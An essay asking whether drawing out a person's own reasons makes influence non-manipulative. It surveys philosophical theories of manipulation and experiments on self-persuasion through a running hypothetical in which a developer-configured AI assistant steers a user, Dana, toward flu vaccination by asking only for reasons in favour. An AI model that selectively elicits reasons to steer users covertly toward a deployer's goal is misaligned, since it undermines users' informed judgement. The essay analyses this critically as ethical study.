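# Self-persuasion: does drawing out a person's own reasons make influence non-manipulative?

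## What self-persuasion is and what the proposed test claims

Self-persuasion is a change of attitude or behaviour caused by arguments that the person produces, usually because someone else has prompted them. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, and counsellors, health campaigners, marketers and designers of AI systems use methods that rely on it. It raises an ethical question as well as the question of how well it works. People tend to resent being talked into something, so asking them for their own reasons can seem a more respectful way to influence them. Critics answer that the person asking the questions still chooses which way to steer the conversation, and that the person answering may not notice.

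Suppose Dana has put off her flu vaccination for two months and mentions this to an AI assistant whose developer has set it up to raise vaccination rates. The assistant asks, "What good might it do you?" It doesn't tell her that flu can be serious or that she ought to go. Dana thinks about it and says the vaccination might save her from losing another week of work, as she did last winter. She would also worry less about her father, who has bad lungs and comes to lunch on Sundays. The assistant repeats both answers and asks if there is anything else. She says she is tired of having it on her list. The assistant repeats that too, and Dana books an appointment.

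A second version is the same up to the booking. Then the assistant asks her for reasons against getting vaccinated and gives her just as long to answer. She says that last year's jab left her with a sore arm and a wasted day, that the clinic is forty minutes away by bus, and that she has heard the vaccine is a poor match for the virus in some years. The assistant repeats these answers as fully as the others and lets her decide whether to book.

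Dana states every reason in both conversations, and the assistant never gives her a supplied argument, meaning a reason that someone else states to her. It uses elicitation, which means leading a person to state reasons by asking questions, as here, or by setting tasks. The first conversation is one-sided elicitation, in which the questioner asks only for reasons that favour the conclusion they want. The second is two-sided elicitation, in which the questioner asks with equal care for reasons for and against. The conversations differ in which of her reasons came up, and the assistant's questions determined that.

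Loman (2019), in *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages*, a doctoral thesis on anti-alcohol campaigns, distinguishes two senses of "self-persuasion". The wide sense covers any argument people make to themselves, whether for going to the gym or for staying on the couch. The narrow sense, which the thesis adopts, covers techniques that get people to produce the means of their own persuasion. In Loman's example, his girlfriend texts him "Why do you have to go to the gym?" to get him to go. If she would rather he stayed in and played video games, she asks why he has to take time to relax. Either way, she is "making me persuade myself in the direction that she intends". The narrow sense raises the ethical question because it involves a second person with an aim.

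Self-persuasion can happen even when the speaker is arguing to convince somebody else. *Self-Generated Persuasion* (Briñol, McCaslin and Petty, 2012) distinguishes people who generate arguments for that purpose from people who try to convince themselves. Dana does neither on purpose and is only answering a question about her own good, which may be why the conversation feels so innocent.

Researchers usually contrast self-persuasion with direct persuasion, which *Quick question or intensive inquiry* (Loman, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) defines as providing people with arguments. The study's direct-persuasion poster fits that definition only loosely. It reads "You have to drink less alcohol!", which is an order without a reason, while the self-persuasion poster asks "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?" Someone who prefers the question to the order might not prefer it to a good argument.

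### Where the idea comes from

Blaise Pascal made this observation long before the experiments. In *Pensées*, a collection of notes published in 1670, after his death, he remarked that "the reasons which they have themselves discovered" generally persuade people better than reasons that occurred to others. His remark is about what works, and the neighbouring notes suggest different answers to whether it is also a good way to treat people. In one, Pascal explains that we love a writer who makes us feel a truth that was already in us because the writer has shown us our own riches. In another, he advises speakers to study the heart until they can be sure that the hearer will be, "as it were, forced to surrender".

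During the Second World War, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his staff tried to get housewives in Iowa to serve kidneys, brains and hearts, which many Americans found repellent. Lewin described the attempt in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943). Some of the women heard a lecture. Others spent about half an hour in a group discussion, where the leader linked nutrition to the war effort and then asked how well a direct appeal would work on housewives like themselves. The leader then took the group "step-by-step" towards accepting responsibility for doing something about the problem. After the discussion brought out why the women or their families rejected these meats, a nutrition expert explained ways around those objections. Finally, the leader asked the women to vote on trying one of the meats in the coming week.

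Lewin denied any attempt to "manipulate the group by high-pressure sales talks", and stressed that each housewife decided for herself what she would do at home. Both points may be right, but the leader knew before the discussion began what conclusion it was meant to reach. The procedure shows why the definition of two-sided elicitation needs the words "with equal care". Lewin's leader drew out objections so that the expert could answer them, but nobody was there to answer the reasons in favour. If Dana's assistant asked what put her off, then met the sore arm with a tip about painkillers and the bus ride with the address of a nearer pharmacy, it would quite possibly be helping her, but the exchange would be closer to the first conversation than to the second.

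In a 1999 essay, *The Power of Self-Persuasion*, the social psychologist Elliot Aronson gathered decades of his own research under the name "self-persuasion". He had trained under Leon Festinger, whose theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when two of their ideas contradict each other, and change one or both to relieve it. Aronson therefore worked indirectly, putting people in situations that gave them a motive to persuade themselves. He applied this strategy to condom use, water conservation and racial prejudice. In his "jigsaw classroom", nobody asks the children for reasons. Each child in a mixed group holds one part of the lesson, and the others have to listen to that child to learn it. Self-persuasion in Aronson's sense therefore includes more than drawing out people's reasons, and a test of stated reasons can cover only part of it.

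In MentorCoach's *The Elliot Aronson Interview* (2010), Aronson says that he can't change other people, only create situations in which they can find the motive to change themselves. He calls this "a little bit like judo": the helper uses the energy a person already has to help them move in a direction they will come to find useful. This presents the method as respectful, but judo also uses people's own weight to throw them, and if a person only later comes to find the direction useful, the helper may have chosen it first. The Erickson Foundation's description of one of his lectures, "inducing people to persuade themselves", has the same ambiguity.

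### The own-reasons test in three strengths

Self-persuasion suggests a rule for telling decent influence from manipulation. Under this rule, which we can call the own-reasons test, influence is not manipulative if it works through reasons the person states for herself. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think wrong, though philosophers dispute the definition. People who find the test attractive could be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

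In the boldest version of the test, being moved by one's own reasons is sufficient to rule out manipulation, so if the reasons that moved Dana are hers, nobody manipulated her. This version is easy to apply because a transcript shows who stated each reason, though not which reasons moved her. But both of Dana's conversations pass, so anyone who thinks the first is worse than the second must either give up this version or find some sense in which the reasons in the first aren't quite hers. One clear case of manipulation through a person's own reasons would refute this version.

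Another claim is that influence respects Dana only if it works through reasons she would state. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show that the one-sided conversation is respectful. The claim is also ambiguous about what "would" means. Suppose a nurse tells Dana that people can pass on flu the day before they feel ill, which Dana didn't know. If the claim covers only reasons Dana would have stated without being told, the nurse's remark is disrespectful, which is hard to believe. If it also covers reasons she would state after hearing them and thinking them over, the remark meets the condition, but so does nearly every honest argument that convinces anyone, and the claim no longer distinguishes eliciting reasons from supplying them.

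The most modest claim is evidential. When Dana states the reasons herself, that is a sign that someone has treated her with respect, and other facts can outweigh it. How good a sign it is depends on a ratio. Let R stand for "she states her own reasons for the conclusion", and suppose for simplicity that respect and manipulation are the only possibilities. Then:

odds of respect given R = prior odds of respect × P(R | respect) / P(R | manipulation)

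If manipulators mostly flatter and frighten people, R is rare among their targets, so the ratio is large and R is useful evidence. But if they have learned to ask Dana's first question, R turns up about as often in their conversations as in anyone else's. The ratio then falls towards 1, and an observer learns almost nothing from hearing her reasons. A transcript with three reasons in favour and none against might even be evidence of manipulation, because even-handed questioning would seldom produce one. So the evidential claim could hold for one profession but not another, or only until the technique became widely known.

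### Two readings of the one-sided conversation

On one reading, the assistant respected Dana's judgement, because it assumed she had reasons of her own and asked her to use them. Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) gives this reading some support. It argues that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, when the giver distrusts her capacity to recognise or weigh what bears on her own good. Giving reasons can then be insulting or intrusive. Dana will have felt this if she has heard the case for flu vaccination every autumn of her adult life. By asking a question, the assistant at least credited her with having thought about vaccination.

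It is less clear whether a question also avoids the intrusion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply that accepts Tsai's main thesis, holds that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. If Dana only wanted the clinic's opening hours, questions about her motives may be as unwelcome as a lecture. Tsai's criterion also concerns the persuader's motive, and there seems to be no reason to apply it only to people who make statements. A developer who chooses a one-sided question because he expects Dana to weigh both sides badly doesn't trust her judgement either. Bondy (2024) discusses epistemic paternalism, which is roughly interfering in other people's inquiry to benefit their knowledge or understanding. One-sided elicitation looks like interference in Dana's inquiry too, and if the developer only cares whether she turns up at the clinic, he can't justify it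 as a benefit to her knowledge or understanding.

On the rival reading, the assistant removed the visible persuader, whom Dana would have scrutinised. If it had argued, she could have asked who was arguing and what they stood to gain. Source correction means discounting a thought because one knows where it came from, and a thought in Dana's own words seems to have no outside source. Researchers who recommend self-persuasion describe something very similar as an advantage. Loman lists three advantages over direct persuasion: people are less likely to detect and correct for information they generated themselves, they feel no reactance (the urge to resist when someone threatens their freedom to choose), and they tend to come up with the reasons they find most compelling.

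These advantages don't all support the same reading. If the method works because Dana finds the reasons that matter most to her, it comes close to respecting her judgement. If it works because she corrects less, the hidden-persuader reading is right. The absence of reactance fits either reading, since she may feel no threat to her freedom because none exists or because she fails to notice one. It is also unsettled which mechanism makes the method work. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* lists mental effort, a wish to appear consistent and the reduction of dissonance alongside weaker correction.

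Researchers also waver in how they describe self-persuasion. Li, van Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Persuasion Increases Healthy Eating Intention Depending on Cultural Background*, write that the method appeals to a "sense of personal autonomy" and also call it a "subtler persuasive technique". A person can feel autonomous without being so. *Self-persuasion as marketing technique*, which applies the method to tipping, notes that people perceive information they generate as more accurate and trustworthy, though that doesn't make it so. *Vaccinating to Protect Others*, about a decision much like Dana's, says self-persuasion can be "strategically targeted" to produce different arguments. Whoever does the targeting has considerable influence over what the person then experiences as her own thinking.

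Both readings of the conversation may be partly right. Dana does worry about her father, and the assistant didn't cause that worry. But she didn't choose to leave the sore arm out of the discussion.

One comparison that would help to show which reading fits better, suggested by Loman's gym message, is to suppose the assistant had asked Dana only what puts her off the vaccination. If that would have left her as firmly against it as the original question left her in favour, then the assistant picked the outcome, however sincere her reasons were. If she would have reached the same decision either way, the question only helped her to a view she already leaned towards.

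One could also present the same reasons to Dana as a stranger's. If "you might not lose another week of work" seems weak to her when a stranger says it but convincing when she says it herself, then she is giving the reason extra weight because it is her own, and it may not deserve that weight. Some of the extra weight would be legitimate, though, because Dana knows what last winter was like and the stranger doesn't.

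Now suppose the assistant discloses its aim, telling Dana at the start that its developer wants her vaccinated and chose the question for that purpose. If her answers still move her, that is some evidence that the method respects her. If they no longer do, the method probably depended on her not knowing. This isn't certain, because people tend to resist any influence that is announced, and even an honest doctor might lose a few patients by opening with "I'm about to try to change your mind."

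## What philosophers mean by manipulation, and what each theory says about elicited reasons

Whether the assistant manipulated Dana depends partly on how one defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) is a good guide to the dispute over definitions, though its author, Robert Noggle, defends one of the competing theories. He separates how to identify manipulation from when and why it is wrong. Someone could therefore conclude that the one-sided conversation was manipulation and still think it did Dana no wrong, given how much she worries about her father.

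Philosophers usually test definitions of manipulation on examples, looking for an obvious case that a definition leaves out or a harmless act that it wrongly includes. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions behind this method may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies. There is no agreed verdict on whether Dana's conversations are manipulative, so they can't refute a theory, but they show what someone would have to believe to reach each verdict.

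### Bypassing reason

People usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works through a person's reasoning, so a natural definition is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Almost everyone would call it manipulation if a subliminal message made people buy Coke without any thought. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) explains that this definition also separates manipulation from coercion. A robber who says "your money or your life" works through his victim's reasoning, even if the threat leaves her only one sensible conclusion.

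By this definition, the assistant did nothing manipulative in either conversation. Dana hears a question, remembers last winter, thinks of her father at Sunday lunch and draws a conclusion. She probably deliberates more than she would have over a leaflet. The definition may explain much of the appeal of the boldest version of the own-reasons test. If manipulation must bypass a person's reasoning, and stating one's reasons is a way of reasoning, then nobody can manipulate a person through reasons she states herself.

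But very little influence completely bypasses a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten things Irving might do to change Tonya's mind, including making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk and getting her to doubt her own judgement. Tonya can still deliberate while he does any of these. If he threatens to sulk, for example, she may think hard about whether getting her way is worth putting up with it.

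A defender can loosen the definition to cover any non-rational influence on deliberation, but it would then count too much as manipulation, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Whether Dana was manipulated would also depend on whether a reason gains force with her merely because she said it. If it does, a non-rational influence affected her deliberation. The same would be true of the two-sided conversation, but there the sore arm and the bus ride would gain force too, so the effects may roughly cancel.

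### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators need not bypass or subvert reasoning. He offers a counterexample to each possible revision of the view that they must.

Gorin begins with a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. The candidate hasn't bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on that inference. A defender might reply that he subverted it instead. If that means stirring up a state that interferes with reasoning, such as panic, another of Gorin's cases is a counterexample. A doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a scarce treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and she refuses. The doctor exploited a bias she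 already had, without stirring up any such state.

Gorin uses the case of Jacques to argue that manipulation need not subvert someone's reasoning, even if subverting it means stopping it from serving her own aims and values. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them and, reasoning just as his own beliefs and values require, kills himself.

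The last repair is to require that reasoning lead people to what they really have good reason to do, which Jacques's surely didn't. Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She can't win on that issue, so she adopts whichever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively. If those policies also happen to be correct, the voters who choose her because of them act on good reasons, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them. In another case, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving you only sound arguments and sensible advice. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin says that if you later found his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

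He concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments, because a manipulator wants effective reasons and good ones are often the most effective.

These cases are not equally convincing, and the case of James and Jacques is the hardest to explain away. Green hides her priorities, so a defender could say that she deceived the voters about something that mattered to them. One could also say that the man with the journal was only preparing to manipulate you. Jongepier and Klenk retell a cleaner case of Gorin's, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. Only her attitude is at fault, and people would disagree about whether she manipulated the voters or just practised democratic politics.

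Each of Gorin's manipulators supplies an argument, a statistic or a quotation. Dana's assistant supplied none of these, so it isn't obvious that Gorin's conclusion applies to it. But suppose James presents no argument and instead asks Jacques, evening after evening, why he is so sure that there is a God and what he would say to someone who doubted it, leaving Jacques to find the holes in his reasoning himself. This seems no better than the original case, and possibly nastier. Jacques has stated every reason he acts on, yet James has still manipulated him into killing himself. This seems to refute the boldest version of the own-reasons test.

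It doesn't follow that the assistant manipulated Dana. James was after money and cared nothing for his cousin's life, while the developer may sincerely want Dana to stay well. Gorin's argument would apply to a developer who earns a fee for each vaccination and would have frightened Dana if fear had produced more bookings. Suppose this developer discovers that people who air their objections keep more of their appointments, and he switches to the two-sided conversation for that reason alone. By Gorin's reasoning he would still be manipulating Dana, though it is hard to say what she would have to complain about. Gorin can accept this result because he thinks manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all.

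### Falling short of one's reasons

If manipulators can work through a person's reasoning, a definition of manipulation has to specify how they affect it. Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Massimo Renzo developed a related idea in 2025. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. Her capacity to reason stays intact, and the manipulator exploits it for his own ends. Renzo thinks manipulation wrongs people because it uses them as a means in a special way, through the capacity by which they govern their own conduct.

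That seems to describe elicitation very well, since the assistant used Dana's reasoning for someone else's purpose. But Renzo's definition also requires an intention that she respond inadequately to her reasons, and it is unclear that anyone had one. If Dana has most reason to choose vaccination, then she made the right choice for good reasons, and a developer who believed this throughout wasn't trying to make her respond badly to them. But perhaps responding adequately also means taking account of what she herself would consider relevant, such as the sore arm, the bus ride and the rumour about a poor match. In that case she did respond inadequately, and the developer chose a question that would have that effect.

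The standard objection to these theories is that they don't settle which sort of reasons a manipulator interferes with. Philosophers recognise many sorts, including objective, subjective and procedural reasons. In Dana's case, whether the one-sided conversation counts as manipulative depends on which sort the theory means, but the two-sided conversation counts as non-manipulative whichever it means.

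Renzo also has an answer to the developer who says he acted for Dana's own good. If I manipulate you towards a goal you already have, Renzo says, I am "still imposing my end on you". This rules out an excuse for manipulation, but it doesn't establish that the developer manipulated Dana.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, guilt if it is undeserved, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to her choice. The theory's great advantage is how well it explains Shakespeare's Iago, who does nearly all of this to Othello. The relevant norms are the manipulator's own. *Interpersonal Manipulation* compares this with deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes to be true.

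The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects variants proposed by other philosophers. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the resulting shortfall is typically against the target's interest. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are a problem for all these accounts, because they look like manipulation but needn't involve a trick. Mills also observes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", but Gorin objects that a good reason can be a lever too.

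By Mills's definition, the assistant doesn't manipulate Dana in either conversation, because nobody passed off a bad reason as a good one. Her father really does have bad lungs. Noggle's remark about attention could count against the one-sided conversation, where she attends only to the benefits. But if the developer sincerely thinks that a sore arm and a bus ride hardly count beside a sick father, her attention is where he believes it should be, and he hasn't tried to trick her. Oddly, then, one-sided questions from a zealot wouldn't be manipulative, but the same questions would be if the developer privately thought Dana's objections were strong.

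Some trickery theorists avoid this by using objective standards instead of the manipulator's own. The verdict then depends on whether vaccination is worth the trouble for Dana, and Barnhill's condition has a similar implication. If the assistant were selling a two-year gym contract, it could ask the same question and get equally sincere answers about energy and sleep, but the verdict might change. Some people will welcome this because they think leading questions are only as bad as what they lead people to do. But if the verdict depends on objective standards, the own-reasons test can't settle whether someone manipulated Dana, because it is based only on the form of the conversation.

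Dana may also come away believing that she has thought the matter through, when she has considered only the reasons for getting vaccinated. If the developer knows this belief is false and wants her to have it, he is manipulating her by Noggle's definition, even if booking was the right decision. Asking her for reasons against it too would make the belief much closer to true.

### Hidden influence and hidden aims

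Dana may be mistaken about her own deliberation, and that possibility leads to the theory that manipulation is covert. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. The best-known version of the idea is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. The definition fits misdirection and framing effects, and it neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

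Dana can see every question, so nothing the assistant said was hidden, but she may overlook a question it didn't ask. If a friend asked her, "Did it ever ask what was putting you off?", she would answer at once that it hadn't, which suggests that she could easily become aware of the slant. She is less likely to notice it without the friend's question. Asked why she booked, Dana would say that she did it for her father and to avoid losing a week's work. That explanation is true but partial, and because it seems complete, she has no particular reason to look for other influences. A leaflet would at least have come to mind as an influence. The one-sided conversation is a borderline case of covert influence, and how close it comes to being covert depends a good deal on who is answering the questions.

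This dependence on the target is one of Klenk's main complaints in *(Online) manipulation* (2021). If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. The same developer, using the same question for the same purpose, would manipulate Dana but not her more suspicious neighbour. Klenk thinks this wrongly suggests that people who could have spotted the influence share the blame, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be dealing with the manipulators. He also uses Barnhill's counterexample of a guilt trip that isn't hidden, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels.

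Some philosophers say that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two versions of this view. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield says they try to change what someone wants or does by methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Drawing out a person's own reasons makes such intentions easy to deny, because the persuader can say, "I only asked her a question." A familiar objection to this view is that a teenager who nags for a new phone is being manipulative even though the intention is obvious.

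Hidden-intent theories treat Dana's two conversations similarly, because the assistant doesn't tell her in either one that its developer wants higher vaccination rates. Asking for her reasons against vaccination might even conceal the aim better, because it makes the assistant look neutral. If the developer stated the aim at the start, neither conversation would hide an intention, but the one-sided conversation would still leave out half of her reasons.

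Susser and his co-authors care about covertness because of its effect on autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* quotes them as writing that hidden influence can lead people to act for reasons "not authentically their own". That description fits Dana's worry about her father poorly, unless a theory of autonomy can explain how a sincere, long-standing reason might not be her own.

### Pressure

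Nagging and guilt trips are easier to explain on the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this view in a 1986 book on informed consent. For example, a doctor might make it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but feels intimidated, and agrees for the sake of the relationship, although he could refuse with some awkwardness. Faden, Beauchamp and King call cases like this manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion.

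Pressure is not a complete definition of manipulation, because misdirection like a conjuror's puts no pressure on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most supporters of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

The assistant put very little pressure on Dana in either conversation. "Is there anything else?" hints that there ought to be, and having just said aloud that her father has bad lungs, she might feel foolish not booking. The same words from her own doctor would put more pressure on her, because she presumably cares what her doctor thinks of her. Asking for reasons against booking would reduce the pressure, since she would then have a respectable reason to give if she declined. But low pressure isn't much of a defence of elicitation, since Loman counts the lack of resistance as one of the technique's advantages.

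Trickery and pressure have so little in common that some philosophers define manipulation as either one, and others stop looking for a definition. Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an act can have to a greater or lesser degree. They include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The one-sided conversation got into Dana's head and wasn't fully transparent, but she seems content with the effect. So it is a mild case of manipulation at most, and the two-sided conversation is milder still. Many people might react to the two conversations in a similar way. But this leaves open whether either conversation was wrong, because Cohen doesn't think that manipulation is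 even typically bad.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own theory concerns how the influencer chooses a method. On his definition, M's action towards S is manipulative if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S the reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk's test for manipulation is whether the influencer chose the method in order to reveal reasons. The definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden or the reasons to be bad, so it covers both the guilt trip and the politician who argues well for causes she cares nothing about. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He later replaced "carelessness"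 with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because a manipulator can take great care over everything except revealing reasons.

The definition concerns why the developer chose elicitation, even though elicitation is an excellent way to reveal reasons, since Dana ends up saying hers aloud. Suppose one developer tests forty opening lines and keeps "What good might it do you?" because it produces the most bookings. Another picks the same line because she thinks people put off vaccinations when they lose sight of why they wanted them. Under this definition, only the first developer acts manipulatively. Dana would have the same conversation with either assistant, so a transcript, which made the own-reasons test easy to apply, can't show whether the developer acted manipulatively.

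The definition has a gap, though, because it covers only reasons *for* doing what the influencer wants. The developer who wants to remind people why they wanted a vaccination cares very much about revealing those reasons, so by this definition she isn't manipulating Dana, even if she deliberately keeps the sore arm and the bus ride out of the conversation. Requiring concern for all the reasons that bear on the choice, including reasons against it, would close the gap. The one-sided conversation would then be manipulative under either developer, unless she had some explanation for leaving out the reasons against. This change seems to be in the spirit of the theory but makes it more demanding, because ordinary advocates seldom care about revealing the case against their position.

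Klenk's theory is already broad. It implies that parents manipulate small children when they get them into their coats by whatever means work best. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulate" without moral condemnation, so one would need a further argument to show that a developer wronged Dana.

The breadth is useful in other respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a platform and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. If Dana's assistant had found its opening question this way, no person would have chosen the question, and it would be difficult to identify the manipulator with intentions that some theories require. On a view like Klenk's, we can ask whether concern for revealing reasons played any part in the selection, or whether the people who built the system took care to ensure that it did.

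Klenk also proposes a separate account of what it is to be manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, even when the beliefs behind it are true. Even if Desdemona had really been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how Iago brought him to believe it. So Dana could have been manipulated even if her reasons are true. To show that she was, she would have to say what injustice the assistant did her, and leaving out a question isn't obviously an injustice.

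### Doesn't every conversation select?

A defender of the one-sided question can reply that nobody can ask about everything, and that any first question from the assistant would have brought some thoughts to Dana's mind and left others out.

Philosophers have already had this argument about nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences that someone builds into a choice to get people to choose better. A surgeon describing an operation has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Because some arrangement is unavoidable, some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately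 bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones had to bump into some people doesn't excuse what he did to his rival. The entry credits Thomas Douglas and Renzo with similar arguments.

The subway case defeats the excuse that influence was unavoidable. Some question had to come first, but that doesn't entitle the developer to choose the one that steers Dana best. The assistant also didn't have to stop after the benefits, since one more question would have turned the first conversation into the second. But the case doesn't show that deliberately selecting questions needs an excuse. Jones's shove is obviously wrong because it makes his rival miss the interview, and Dana suffered no comparably obvious harm.

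Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, offers an argument that it often does. In his example Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that he would take as evidence against her position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", and for it to occur five things must be true:

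- The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
- She sincerely believes the claim and thinks it justified.
- She knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves it out for fear that it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob because Bob would naturally want to decide using all the evidence he considers relevant, and he hasn't agreed to let her edit it. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it can't work if Bob knows about it and has to consent.

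Dana's one-sided conversation only partly resembles this. The assistant couldn't withhold the sore arm or the bus ride, because it had never heard of them. Dana knew about them and was free to bring them up, whereas Bob can't mention facts he doesn't know. But a developer who works on vaccination surely knows that people who put it off for two months tend to have some objection, and can choose a question unlikely to bring it out. This is weaker than suppressing evidence, though it also seems to rely on the other person not noticing that something is missing.

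Breakey also says when selecting points is innocent. A persuader may put her best points first, and if she runs out of time, she needn't apologise for what she left out. That excuse is weaker in a long conversation, and an assistant with time to ask Dana "Is there anything else?" had time to ask what put her off the vaccination. It also matters whether people expect a one-sided case. They know that a salesman will give only one side, much as people on a date, in Todd's example, know that the other person may be wearing cologne to seem attractive. If Dana had opened an app labelled with the name of a vaccination campaign, she could have allowed for the slant. She had less reason to if she was talking to a general-purpose assistant and happened to mention the vaccination.

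The best defence of the one-sided question may be that Dana's thinking was already lopsided. Gorin describes a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits her considered judgement. He still calls this manipulation, but he sees nothing wrong with it, because it leads her to the choice her own reasoning would have reached without the depression. Dana isn't ill, but she may have decided in October that the vaccination was worth having and then spent two months thinking about the bus. In that case, a question about the benefits would restore the balance. The assistant couldn't know whether this was true, because it never asked what had been holding her up.

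## Experiments comparing people's own arguments with supplied ones

How much the assistant's question influenced Dana depends partly on why her own reasons persuade her. If a reason persuades her more merely because she said it, a one-sided question can influence her in a way that a leaflet giving the same reasons can't. If it persuades her because it touches on something she cares about, the question may have done little more than save her from reading reasons that don't matter to her. Most psychologists who have compared people's own arguments with supplied ones wanted to know which work better, but a few of their experiments also help to explain why.

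### Speakers, listeners and readers

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had people give an informal talk in favour of a conclusion the experimenters had picked, about cinemas, the meat supply or a cure for the common cold. Loman recounts that giving the talk changed people's opinions more than listening to it did. Speakers and listeners met the same arguments, so better arguments can't explain the difference. But the speakers had improvised, so their arguments may have suited them better than they suited the listeners.

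In 1956, King and Janis tried to separate the effect of thinking up arguments from the effect of giving a talk, with compulsory military service as the topic. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarizes the studies by the pair. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards it than people who only heard the speech or people who read out a prepared speech and concentrated on their delivery. Saying the words aloud evidently wasn't enough to produce the larger change. Janis and King thought that the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments.

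Arguing for a position one doesn't hold is called counter-attitudinal advocacy. Dana didn't quite do this, because nobody assigned her a view she rejected. The early experiments are still relevant to her because later researchers kept finding the effect as they made the task smaller, even without an audience. They replaced the talk with an essay, then a short list of reasons, and eventually a question on a poster.

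In a 1968 study by Anthony Greenwald and Stuart Albert, students improvised arguments about what undergraduate education should be like. They accepted their own arguments more readily than other people's and remembered them better. The memory result is very solid in general. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, analysed 310 experiments on the memory advantage of material that people generate over material that they read. Their analysis suggests that a week later Dana will remember the reasons the assistant drew out of her better than anything she read in a leaflet, and that she won't have the same advantage in remembering the sore arm, which she never mentioned. It doesn't show that her own reasons convince her more, because it concerns memory and not persuasion.

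It is harder to tell from a design like this whether people also scrutinise their own arguments less. Other experimenters have tested this by showing people their own arguments as if they were a stranger's.

### Dissonance or biased scanning

Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation from Janis's. In their experiment, students spent an hour on extremely dull tasks, and then some were paid one dollar and others twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got twenty. According to dissonance theory, twenty dollars was enough to excuse the lie but one dollar wasn't, so the students who got one dollar relieved their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. If self-persuasion generally works this way, the reasons people state are close to rationalisations, and the fact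 that people stated them would be weak evidence that anyone had respected their judgement.

Janis's rival explanation was biased scanning. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, describes it as a temporary motive to look for supporting arguments, which arises when someone agrees to argue for a position. On this view, the arguments she finds are what persuade her, and any problem lies in how she searched for them.

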